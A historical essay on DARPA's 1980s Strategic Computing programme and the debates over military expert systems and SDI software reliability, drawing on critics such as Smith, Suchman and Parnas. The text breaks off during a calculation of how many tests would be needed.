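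Missile defence was DARPA's most extreme example. The agency wrote that systems to stop strategic nuclear missiles would have to react so quickly that they would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automation, although the factors affecting their decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. In the radar story, people adapted over several days, but a missile defence would have only minutes, so its designers would have to build in the adaptation beforehand, for an attack that nobody had ever seen. Computer scientists soon began arguing about whether this was possible.

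### How an expert system reasons

DARPA's main answer to the radar problem was the expert system, which reasons with if-then rules. Engineers write the rules after questioning human specialists, and a general program applies them. When the known facts satisfy the "if" part of a rule, the program "fires" the rule and adds its conclusion to the facts. The new fact may then satisfy other rules.

The following four rules are an invented illustration, much cruder than those of a real system:

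1. If enemy bridging units are within 20 kilometres of a river and artillery is moving up behind them, the enemy is preparing to cross.
2. If the enemy is preparing to cross and only one site has a road that can carry tanks, he will cross at that site.
3. If the enemy will cross at a site and a tank division is within 12 hours' march of it, the division will follow him over.
4. If a tank division will follow a crossing and its road runs over a bridge that aircraft can reach, propose destroying the bridge before the division gets there.

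Suppose reports place two bridging companies 15 kilometres from a river, with artillery moving up behind them. The map shows one suitable crossing site, and a tank division is ten hours away on a road with a bridge. Rule 1 produces the conclusion that the enemy is preparing to cross. Rule 2 combines this with the map to predict the site. Rule 3 predicts that the tank division will follow, and rule 4 proposes an air strike on the bridge. An officer who asks for the reasons can trace them back from the strike to the bridging companies. DARPA considered this a great advantage over conventional programs, whose workings users could not see. It also expected that people could change the rules quickly, which is how an expert system would have helped with the radar.

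Designers could also attach a degree of confidence to each rule. If specialists think that the first three rules hold 80, 70 and 90 per cent of the time when their conditions are met, a simple system multiplies the figures and predicts the tank division's move with about 50 per cent confidence, a figure based only on the specialists' opinions.

If the enemy parks dummy bridging vehicles by the river, rule 1 still fires and the other rules follow. An officer who asks for an explanation gets a clear, orderly account of why the system expects a crossing, even though none is coming. Engineers call this brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail abruptly in situations its designers did not foresee. They can write an exception for dummy vehicles once somebody has thought of it, but each new rule may interact with all the others. A system with 20,000 rules has nearly 200 million pairs that might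 interact.

### Three applications and their targets

DARPA chose three applications for Strategic Computing: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier's battle group. It wanted to involve all three services and to "pull" the technology along, because each application required things that computers could not yet do. The programme was to receive $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million over five years. The applications would get only $6 million of the first year's money and $27 million of the third year's. Most of the rest would go to computer designs, chips, software, and the equipment and networks that researchers shared. Strategic Computing was therefore mainly a computing research programme in its early years, though DARPA expected spending on the applications to grow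 quickly in the late 1980s.

The autonomous vehicle was to travel up to 50 kilometres cross-country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, avoid unexpected obstacles, find its position from landmarks and, on arrival, identify targets and report them. The pilot's associate would take over routine work in the cockpit, watch for signs of malfunction and respond to speech. Each pilot would train his own associate. Associates would also hold the tactics of experienced pilots and current intelligence about the enemy, to help a newcomer on his first day of combat. They would automatically share some of what they learned with one another.

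DARPA expressed the size of the task in rules and in the speed at which a computer could fire them:

| System | Rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems in 1983 | about 2,000 | 50–100 rules a second |
| Vehicle navigation | about 6,500 | 7,000 rules a second |
| Pilot's associate | several thousand for basic flight systems alone | perhaps 100 times the existing speed |
| Naval battle management | about 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |
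| Goal for expert systems in general | 30,000 | 12,000 rules a second, at up to five times real time |

The vehicle's vision was harder still. It would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. DARPA estimated that the project's long-range aims would require a trillion. A university's experimental robot needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved down a corridor. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same calculation would have to run about 15,000 times faster, and open country is far more complex than a corridor. The computers also had to fit within 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

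The plan set dates for advances that nobody yet knew how to make. Vision systems were to recognise simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to maps by 1988 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. By 1993, a language system was to understand streams of text and help several users plan. DARPA treated the schedule as adjustable and cautioned that its figures for rules per second were only for comparison, because later rules would be more complex than existing ones.

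Computing speed was the easier problem, because chips were improving steadily and many processors could share the work. An expert system's rules had to come from people, and DARPA acknowledged that getting knowledge out of experts and into a usable form took more time than any other part of building the system.

### Battle management at sea and on land

The fleet system was the most ambitious attempt so far to automate the work of a commander's staff. It would display friendly and enemy forces, the weather and the strike plan, then generate hypotheses about the enemy's intentions, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking. It would draw up possible courses of action, run a very fast simulation of each, and compare the predicted outcomes by criteria such as protecting the group's own ships, damaging the enemy and obeying the rules of engagement. Once the commander had picked an option,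 the system would write and distribute the operation plan. It would then compare events with the simulation to show when the plan needed changing. After each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules based on the results.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme, this covers information analysis and much of decision selection, which SAGE had left to people. The commander would still choose, but from options that the software had generated and compared based on how its designers weighed a damaged ship against a missed target.

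DARPA wrote that no existing system directly helped anyone generate options, assess uncertainty or reconcile conflicting goals. It planned to build on expert systems and displays it was already developing with the Navy aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*. It also required each application to test the technology at a realistic scale, in case methods that worked in the laboratory failed on larger problems. This was a sensible precaution, but like SAGE's trials, such tests could measure only capacity, not performance against a real enemy. A system that learned from each phase of a battle would also have to rely on its designers' guesses during the first phase.

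On land, DARPA expected much of the same hardware and software to work with different data for army headquarters at corps, division and battalion level. It acknowledged that land combat might even be a better subject than the carrier group. The programme later took on an Army system called AirLand Battle Management (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). It was meant to help army staffs, chiefly at corps level, assess the enemy and prepare and compare plans. A corps staff's job is harder than a carrier group staff's in at least one respect, because it must track thousands of vehicles that can hide in woods and towns, while a fleet tracks far fewer ships and aircraft against open sea and sky.

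### The Defense Science Board's study

In January 1983, nine months before DARPA's plan, the Pentagon's research chief asked a panel of outside advisers which military uses of new computers deserved priority. The panel, chaired by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, issued its report in December 1984. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* recommended seven applications: simulating warfare, assessing and managing battles, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, ballistic missile defence, the pilot's associate and logistics.

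The panel called DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to force the technology forward and to measure its progress. But it contrasted a typical laboratory demonstration, with 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death application, which would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The panel thought that obtaining the rules might cost more than everything else, including hardware, because whoever writes them has to understand the human behaviour that the program is meant to imitate. In war, that means understanding how good commanders decide, which people had long disagreed about.

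As one solution, the panel suggested developing expert systems that could read text and build their own rules from it without constant human supervision. But a program can do this only if it understands what it reads, and DARPA's own schedule put that ability years away.

Lederberg reported that the members still disagreed, mainly over when the applications would be ready. Some worried that the report might improperly influence what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. The members also could not agree on how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat, but they all agreed that the armed forces had barely begun to use the ordinary computers already on sale. These Pentagon advisers endorsed the programme as research but could not say when it would be usable in combat. The Defense Science Board printed their conflicting views as signed appendices, each with a caution that it did not represent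 a consensus.

### How closely doctrine and computing were linked

Critics of Strategic Computing came to see it as a means of carrying out AirLand Battle, and the program did suit the doctrine. AirLand Battle required staffs to predict enemy moves days ahead and to coordinate air and ground forces faster than the enemy could react. DARPA offered machines that would predict the enemy's intentions and draw up plans quickly. It described a future of faster warfare and promised new defences against "massed forces", NATO's central worry. It also listed "deep-penetration reconnaissance" among the uses of an autonomous land vehicle.

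The formal connection in 1983 was weak, however. DARPA did not mention AirLand Battle in the chapters where it explained the military need and described its three applications. It began with an aircraft carrier, partly because it already had a project aboard one, whereas a programme designed to carry out the Army's doctrine would presumably have begun with a corps headquarters. DARPA said it chose the applications according to how well they would drive the technology, what existing work they could build on and whether all three services would take part. The doctrine did not depend on the programme either. Skinner distinguished AirLand Battle, which relied on the equipment the Army had, from AirLand Battle 2000, a separate concept for exploiting technology expected by the end of the century. Critics said the doctrine relied on weapons and sensors that did not exist, but Skinner thought much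 of this criticism came from confusing the two.

The clearest direct link between the doctrine and DARPA's programme is the Army's AirLand Battle Management project, which took its name from the doctrine, but it came after the original plan. For that plan, critics had to infer a common purpose from similar language and matching needs. The inference is reasonable up to a point, because both documents respond to the same Soviet threat and DARPA wanted the services as customers. But Roland and Shiman found that even the programme's veterans disagreed about its goals, so any single account of its purpose needs some caution.

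## The computer professionals' objections, 1983–1987

DARPA needed computer scientists to carry out its plan, but some of the plan's most persistent critics came from that profession. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for researchers worried about nuclear war. Finn and DuPont recount that graduate students and researchers from nearby Stanford University joined the discussion, and that the group registered as a non-profit in early 1983. At its peak in 1988–89, it had 21 chapters and about 3,100 paying members.

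Some CPSR members had worked on military computing, including Severo Ornstein, a SAGE veteran. The Pentagon paid for much of American computer science, and a job at PARC was one way to do research without asking DARPA for money. PARC's managers did not support the group's activism, but they did not threaten anyone over it. Elsewhere, a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because so much research depended on military funds.

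CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. CPSR's members disagreed about whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or only because it would not work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, often led discussions of this question. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, wanted to concentrate on the technical limits of computers.

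CPSR mostly chose technical arguments, although it drew moral conclusions from them. These arguments had an advantage because a computer scientist has special authority on software but not on the ethics of war. They also carried a risk, because DARPA was paying engineers to make the systems work, and a critic who objected only that the systems would fail would have no objection left if the engineers succeeded.

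### The argument against Strategic Computing

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published an assessment of DARPA's plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. A version appeared in February 1985 in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading journal of the computing profession, and the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it. They wrote that they did not object to military projects as such or doubt that artificial intelligence was a powerful technology. They objected to relying on it for decisions in critical military situations. Their argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

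1. An AI system, like any computer system, may act wrongly in a situation nobody anticipated.
2. War produces such situations.
3. Armed forces should therefore not let AI systems make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

The three critics used an argument about common sense to support a stronger claim than that an AI system may act wrongly, which is also true of people. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because the friend can work that out from a lifetime of experience. Nobody can list in advance which parts of that experience will matter, and people seldom notice that they are using it. Engineers therefore cannot capture it by interviewing a specialist and writing down rules. The critics concluded that the expert systems of the time lacked the common sense of even a small child.

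This is a strong objection to expert systems, which depended on knowledge that specialists could put into words. It is a weaker objection to computers in general, because even if people cannot write common sense down, a machine might acquire it in some other way.

Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who later became CPSR's president, also feared that expert systems isolate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. An intelligence officer who wrongly predicts a river crossing finds out within a day and is more careful next time, but a specialist who supplied the same prediction as a rule, in an office two years earlier, may never hear that it failed.

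Some AI researchers outside the protest movement also thought their field was promising too much. In a discussion published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than a few years. They feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster. McDermott sketched a worst case, set five years ahead, that began with Strategic Computing. As a precedent, the CPSR critics cited fully automatic translation, which many people in the 1950s had expected soon and which still did not exist in 1985. They added that researchers who failed to give machines "understanding" tended to redefine the word to fit what they had built.

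### Cooper's reply: machines that adapt

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed in 1984 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that current programs adapted poorly to surprises, as the plan had complained. He promised that Strategic Computing would solve the problem with "adaptive, intelligent computers". These machines would use expert knowledge to solve complex reasoning problems, and might eventually predict the consequences of different military actions. Commanders could then concentrate on larger strategic questions instead of managing large amounts of information. The trade paper *Electronic News* reported the testimony, and Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied the report to an online discussion group.

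The systems Cooper could already demonstrate were much more limited. One, which had a small vocabulary, recognised spoken commands and answered in a synthetic voice. He also had a budget to defend, and according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, people at the time thought that Washington would not support the programme envisioned by Robert Kahn, its intellectual leader, so Cooper helped to build the pitch around three military systems. His testimony may have been sincere, but the adaptive computer was a goal of the research he was asking Congress to fund.

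An adaptive machine would also need the right conditions to learn. Smith (1985) observed in *The Limits of Correctness* that acting in the world can show whether one's picture of it is right, but that learning from this requires being able to perceive the result, revise the picture and recover from minor mistakes. A radar crew that loses four aircraft on Monday can change its methods by Friday, but a defence against a mass nuclear attack would probably have to work the first time.

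An enemy can also exploit the learning. If a ship's computer learns from each raid, the enemy can send harmless flights along the same route every morning for two weeks, until the computer learns to treat them as harmless, and then attack along that route. Cooper's answer is most convincing when mistakes are frequent, visible and minor, but CPSR was worried about decisions where one mistake could be fatal.

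### How unpredictable, and compared with whom?

DARPA had based its funding request on the claim that war is unpredictable, so the critics hardly had to argue the point. DARPA concluded that commanders needed much better computers, but the critics thought that reliable decisions might be impossible in such conditions, "with computers or with humans".

The computer professionals cited false alarms in missile warning, including the one caused by NORAD's faulty chip and others set off by a moonrise and a flock of geese. These cases show that unanticipated events can fool a warning system even in peacetime, when no enemy is trying to deceive it. They are weaker evidence about the other tasks in DARPA's plan. If a pilot's assistant misreads an engine fault, for example, the pilot may notice and correct the error.

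The biggest gap in the argument is between its premises and its conclusion. A machine's failures in unanticipated situations are a reason to keep people in charge only if people do better, or if the failures are bad enough to outweigh the machine's advantages elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine errs in 1 per cent of the situations its designers foresaw and 60 per cent of those they did not, while a human crew errs in 10 per cent and 30 per cent. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the machine does less harm when fewer than about 23 per cent of situations are unforeseen. If a mistake in an unforeseen situation is ten times as harmful as any other, the limit falls to about 3 per cent.

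Testers can measure how often the machine and the crew err in known situations, but they cannot measure beforehand what share of situations in a war will be unforeseen. An enemy who discovers the machine's weakness will create as many unforeseen situations as possible. The critics' case is stronger when errors are irreversible, as in a nuclear launch, while the case for automation is stronger in routine work, where mistakes do little harm and surprises are rare.

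Cooper suggested that machines might prevent a president's mistakes. In April 1984 he and two other officials told senators that destroying Soviet missiles soon after launch might leave the White House no time to decide, and that a computer might have to decide instead. Senator Joseph Biden asked about an error that provoked a real Soviet attack, and was beginning to suppose that the president had made a mistake when Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that he was now convinced he did not want Cooper running the programme. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted the exchange from the *Los Angeles Times*. Cooper's remark was made in a heated moment and was not a design, but a machine that prevented a president's mistakes would need a way to determine which decision was right, and Cooper did not explain how it would do so.

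Critics of CPSR could still reply that people also fail in unanticipated situations. Smith agreed. He wrote that people should be uneasy about a plan to let a computer decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, and also about a plan to make a person decide that quickly. He suggested looking for ways to slow weapons down through arms treaties. This is a good answer for nuclear launch, because governments can choose forces that do not require a decision in minutes. It does not help a ship's crew with a missile 30 seconds away, because either a person or a machine has to respond in that time, and the choice between them depends on which would do it better.

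The three critics also applied their argument too broadly. They wrote that DARPA promoted the view that machines could largely, if not totally, replace people in critical decisions. That was close to what DARPA expected for missile defence, but the fleet system and the pilot's associate were meant to assist people. The argument applies directly to machines that decide. To extend it to machines that advise, the critics needed to show that commanders would come to depend on the advice. This is plausible, but they did not show it.

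### A different verdict from the same laboratory

Strategic Computing had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC. Five months after the assessment appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the same journal published Mark Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985). Stefik judged the programme ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps flawed by overscheduling and problems of definition.

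Stefik's verdict conflicts with CPSR's less than it seems. A research programme can be a sensible way to build better computers even if nobody should trust the results with a decision about nuclear war. His concern about the schedule also gives the critics some support, because the later the adaptive machines arrived, the longer the armed forces would have to manage with inflexible ones.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about what the money would do to computer science. Finn and DuPont write that supporters saw a chance to change research for generations, which was what CPSR feared. The three critics objected to DARPA's strict timetables and to its use of weapons projects to direct research that had previously been guided by scientists. Newman made a similar complaint in 1984. The discussion group's moderator replied that the military had always paid for research with its own needs in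 mind, and that work such as teaching computers to interpret images had still proved useful to civilian industry.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, held in Budapest in the summer of 1985. He began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers doubted the report because international tension was fairly low, the equipment was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected off the moon, which had risen.

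The Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, which uses mathematics to prove programs correct. Smith concluded that such a proof would not have prevented the moonrise alarm.

To see why, take his example of a program that splits a number *C* into two factors. Its specification is:

Given *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*.

The specification states what the answer must be like, and the program contains the steps for finding it. A proof of correctness shows that any system following those steps will satisfy the specification. Suppose a user enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is still valid, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the person who wrote the specification forgot to rule out 1. If a new version of the specification excludes 1, the program can return −1 and −14, which are equally useless but still satisfy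 it.

In this case the user notices the error at once. In the moonrise case, the specification depended on an inadequate model of the world. Designers need a model, a simplified description that leaves some features out, because no program can represent everything. But the program then acts in the actual world, including the parts the model omits. The warning system's designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon, and they could have proved that every line of the program met its specification without discovering the omission.

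Mathematics can prove that a program agrees with its model, but Smith held that no theory existed to show that the model agrees with the world. He wanted computer scientists to stop calling such proofs "correctness" and call them "relative consistency", because they show only that two formal descriptions are compatible.

Designers cannot close the gap just by writing longer specifications. Smith imagined a contract that specified a refrigerator's temperature, power use, volume and cost. A supplier could meet those terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a machine that flung objects across the kitchen whenever someone opened the door. People reading a contract use common sense to fill in the many unwritten requirements, but a computer carrying out a specification has no common sense to draw on.

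John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, was much more enthusiastic about proof. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) he called it a "mathematical disgrace" that programmers relied on trying out examples. He argued that programs are mathematical objects, so people should prove their properties as they prove theorems. McCarthy was right that a few successful examples cannot establish how a program will behave on every input. But his argument was about whether a program meets its specification. Smith could accept all of it and still ask whether the specification suited the world.

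A few false alarms were not enough evidence for Smith's claim that systems often fail because of bad models. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, later gave it broader support, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, verification, which checks software against its requirements, addresses a less common cause of these accidents.

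### A rule the enemy has learned to break

The gap between model and world matters even more in battle management, because an enemy can widen it on purpose. Imagine a program that assigns a corps's aircraft to enemy regiments. Its designers have noticed that a regiment preparing to attack uses its radios more, so they write this specification:

Every hour, rank the enemy regiments by their number of radio transmissions and send four aircraft against each, starting at the top, until no aircraft remain.

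The corps has 12 aircraft. Intelligence officers report 220 transmissions an hour from regiment A, 180 from B, 150 from C and 40 from D. The program sends four aircraft each against A, B and C. Programmers can prove that it will rank the regiments correctly and never assign the same aircraft twice, whatever numbers it receives.

After a few days the enemy commander works out that regiments with busy radios get bombed. He orders D to prepare its attack by courier and telephone cable, and sends trucks with transmitters to three empty woods to imitate A, B and C. The program receives the same numbers as before, so all 12 aircraft bomb the woods, and D attacks without interference.

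The proof remained valid throughout. The program ranked the reports correctly and sent the aircraft where the specification required. But the program was useful only while regiments about to attack transmitted more than others. They did so when the designers studied the enemy, but the enemy changed its transmissions after learning that the corps relied on this pattern.

Simulation may not reveal the problem either. If programmers build 1,000 simulated battles in which regiments always transmit more before attacking, the program will choose the right targets in all of them. Smith argued that a simulation tests a program only against a model, because programmers build the simulated world from a model too. A field exercise would be a better test if the officers playing the enemy could invent tricks and had time to learn how the program behaves, but a real enemy might still think of other tricks.

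The proof is still useful because it rules out faults such as sending aircraft twice to one regiment and never to another. Smith also valued preparing a proof because it makes designers state their model clearly. Once they have written down the assumption that busy radios indicate an attack, an intelligence officer can watch for signs that it is no longer true, such as heavy radio traffic from a wood that no fuel trucks visit.

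That officer needs the authority to overrule the program, which creates a difficulty that Smith described in general terms. If designers exclude people, they can be surer of what the system will do, but nobody can correct it when the model fails. Including people allows for correction, but designers can then no longer prove much about the whole system, because nobody can specify human behaviour formally. They often avoid this problem by proving only how the machine will respond to each of its operator's actions. Such a proof could establish that pressing a button launches aircraft, but not that the officer will press it for good reasons.

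Smith's argument is stronger against some uses of computers in battle than others. He borrowed Winograd's idea of "systematic domains", in which people can define the relevant objects and relationships clearly in advance. Warehouse inventories fit this description well and the flight paths of airliners approaching an airport fit it fairly well, but negotiations during a conflict do not. A corps could give a computer its fuel accounts with some confidence, and perhaps the timetable for its own aircraft. Estimating what the enemy intends to do next is much further from a systematic domain, but DARPA wanted battle management to include such estimates.

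Smith wrote that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time in the setting it was made for, with room for failures along the way. Unlike a program that keeps fuel accounts, one that predicts a Soviet attack cannot build that record in peacetime.

Smith thought people faced the same limit, because human reasoning also uses partial models. Societies allow for this by asking people to be reliable and responsible instead of provably correct. An army expects a soldier to interpret orders in light of the situation, and may court-martial one who follows an order to murder civilians. Smith thought responsible machines might be possible in principle, but that artificial intelligence was nowhere near producing them. He added that even a responsible machine would sometimes be wrong, as responsible people are.

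### Suchman on plans

Suchman raised a related problem about plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers assumed that a user follows a plan, so the system matched the user's actions to the steps of a known procedure and displayed the next instruction. But it could detect only actions that affected the machine, such as pressing a button or closing a cover. It could not detect the users' conversation, even if they were telling each other that they were lost. If they pressed the expected button for the wrong reason, the system still displayed the next instruction.

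Suchman concluded that plans do not control what people do as a program controls a computer. A canoeist may study a stretch of rapids and plan a route between the rocks. Once in the water, she responds to the current with skills that the plan does not describe. The plan still helps by putting her in a good position to use those skills. Suchman used the term "situated action" to describe how action depends on circumstances that nobody can fully specify beforehand.

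Like the photocopier, a program that infers an enemy's plan from radar tracks and radio signals receives only a few traces of what people are doing. Its problem is worse, because the copier's users wanted the machine to understand them, while the enemy may be producing some of the traces to mislead the program.

Suchman's distinction also applies to a commander's own forces. Under AirLand Battle's mission orders, commanders were to use a plan much as the canoeist does. Software that compared events with the plan, as DARPA's fleet system was to do, might record a battalion's early river crossing as a deviation, even if crossing early served the plan's purpose better than keeping to the schedule.

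However, the canoe example leaves out the coordination that an army needs. A canoeist can change course without asking anyone, but the units that support a battalion also rely on its plan to know who will be where, and when. Software that quickly sent everyone a change of plan would be useful even if it could not determine whether the change was wise.

### *Computers in Battle*

In 1987 David Bellin and Gary Chapman, then CPSR's executive director, brought many of these critics together in a book, *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* Ornstein wrote the opening chapter. Chapman wrote about the new generation of high-technology weapons, Alan Borning about computer reliability and nuclear war, and Tom Athanasiou about artificial intelligence as a military technology. Jonathan Jacky of the University of Washington wrote the chapter on Strategic Computing. The table of contents lists no separate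 chapter on battle management.

In a message to an online group on military science, Jacky (1989) called the book "quite partisan" but very thoroughly researched. It emphasised weapons that its contributors considered dangerous or poorly conceived, and described many systems without much technical detail. He recommended its bibliography as the best available. Borning's chapter alone had more than 140 references, which he and his colleagues had collected over about five years.

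Jacky's own chapter was as much a political history as a technical critique. According to his later summary in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, it explained how DARPA had helped launch American computer science, and described the tensions that followed when this formerly benevolent sponsor of general research became "militant and politicized". He accused the programme's defenders in the Pentagon of bluster and its supporters among computer scientists of evasion. The chapter is therefore one side of an argument, though Jacky had followed that argument closely.

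*Computing, research, and war* describes an undergraduate course on military computing and its limits that computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, taught in 1987. The course covered weapons that find targets with little human help, battle management systems, and war games used to evaluate weapons and strategies. The instructors did not think every computer scientist had to refuse military money to act responsibly. One computer science major told them that he or she had not realised how much advancing technology mattered to the military, and would have to think seriously about which work to accept.

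No evidence from combat could yet answer the question in the book's subtitle, because no armed force had used any of DARPA's three applications in war. The book had to argue from false alarms, the behaviour of ordinary software and the nature of programs. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an official missile-defence panel in 1985, wrote the chapter on how far anyone could trust the computers inside weapons.

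## The dispute over missile-defence software, 1985–1988

Parnas had declined to help plan software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defence against nuclear missiles. SDI grew out of a March 1983 speech in which President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the programme. Everyone involved accepted that such a defence would depend on computers, but they disagreed about whether a government could rely on software whose first real use would be in a nuclear war.

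### Thirty minutes to manage a battle

A Soviet land-based missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and the defence would face a different problem at each stage of the flight. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the panel Parnas had left, describes these stages. For the first few minutes the engines burn, and the missile is bright, large and fragile. It then releases a carrier that sends out about ten warheads, and perhaps decoys, on slightly different paths. Warheads and decoys coast through space together for most of the flight. The atmosphere then separates the heavy objects from the light ones, but by that point the last layer of defence may have only 40 seconds.

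Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, listed what the battle-management software had to do. It had to give warning, work out where the missiles came from and where they were going, and assign each target to particular sensors and weapons. It also had to tell warheads from decoys, control the weapons, and judge after each shot whether the target was destroyed. These tasks depend on one another. If the software wrongly records a hit, a warhead gets through, and if it wrongly records a miss, the defence wastes another interceptor.

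In a 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams estimated that the system would have to handle thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. An official study in 1983 had estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of code, and some later estimates were several times higher.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, expected people to have little part in the fighting. In *SDI* (1988), a study Congress had requested, it expected commanders to decide how alert the system should be and whether to activate it. Computers would then choose the weapons, the targets and the moment to fire. Even the decision to activate would be rushed. In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to establish that an attack shown on NORAD's screens was false,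 and by then the engines of real missiles might have burned out.

### Parnas resigns

In 1985 the SDIO paid nine scientists $1,000 a day to identify the computing problems that would have to be solved before the country could deploy such a defence. Parnas attended the first meeting, thought about the problem and resigned on 28 June. With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays explaining why the software would not be trustworthy. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported the resignation in the New York Times.

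He was harder to dismiss than some other critics because he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, including the Navy's A-7, and was still a consultant to the Navy. He also wrote that he had no objection to weapons development in general.

### Why software differs from a bridge

Parnas began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Engineers describe most physical structures with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. If a bridge holds steady under 10 tonnes and under 20, they can be confident that it will under 15. They can't assume this of a program, which may work with 10 targets and with 20 but fail with exactly 16 because one faulty instruction runs only in that case.

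Engineers can test a device in every possible state if it has only a few. They can also trust a computer chip with very many states, because it consists largely of copies of small, fully tested circuits. Software has far more states and little repetition. The Office of Technology Assessment cited the computer scientist John Shore, who calculated that testing an eight-digit calculator's addition program on every pair of numbers, at one pair a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

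Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They write a program, test it, release it when they are finding new errors slowly enough, and correct it as users report more. Parnas described helicopters taking programmers to Navy ships to change software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers used in Vietnam. He thought that software becomes reliable only through such corrections. A missile defence would have only one battle, lasting perhaps half an hour, which would leave no time for corrections.

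### An enemy that nobody could specify

The next difficulty was that the enemy could invalidate the software's assumptions about its targets. Such assumptions determine how weapons software recognises targets, how often it takes measurements and which signals it discards as noise. Soviet engineers would choose the real characteristics of the warheads and decoys, and could change some of them on the day of the attack. If the program treated tumbling objects as decoys, for example, they could make the warheads tumble.

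The attackers would also choose which parts of the defence to disable. Parnas had seen programs cope with broken equipment only when their designers knew from experience which failures to expect, the failures were rare and unrelated, and the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm. A defence under nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions.

He then considered methods that might rescue the project. Better software engineering reduced errors but did not remove them, and it worked best for people who had built similar systems, while nobody had built one like this. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its programs with the best academic methods. The work was supposed to take two to four years but was still unfinished in 1985. He wrote that he could not build the missile-defence software even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect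 another 20 years of research to change that.

Parnas trusted expert systems even less than ordinary programs, because their builders kept adding rules for overlooked cases until nobody could predict when the program would fail. He also doubted that any human specialist could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If none could, engineers building an expert system for missile defence had nobody to get the rules from.

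Automatic programming, in which a computer produces a program from a person's specification, could not help people who did not know what to specify. Program verification had the same defect, which Smith described that year in "The Limits of Correctness". It was also far too limited. The programs Parnas had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions.

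The last essay was about money. Some colleagues had told Parnas that the software was impossible but that the project should continue because it would pay for good research. He called this a pretence and complained that everyone on the panel stood to profit if the programme went on.

His low opinion of expert systems and proofs was a judgement about the methods of 1985, and better methods could overturn it. But his points about the unknown enemy and the single, unrehearsed battle would apply to software written by any method.

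### Never built or never trusted

Parnas made two claims. In his introduction he wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". At the end of his essay on the missile-defence software he wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The second claim is weaker and much easier to defend, because it allows that the software might stop a Soviet attack.

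Parnas based his claim that nobody could build the software mainly on his own experience and his admission that he would not know how. This was serious testimony from a specialist, but it left room for other specialists to disagree, as some did.

Parnas (1986) soon shifted his emphasis to trust, arguing in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that people would never trust the software because they could not verify it through actual use. He connected this to Reagan's aim of ending the United States' dependence on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. A president who doubted the defence would keep the country's retaliatory missiles, so the defence would fail at its purpose even if it would have worked.

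### How many tests would be enough

A calculation that Parnas did not make shows how much testing such trust would require. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of battles. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim, with confidence *C*, that the failure rate is below *p* need this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. The number of trials they need, all without a failure, is therefore

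*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

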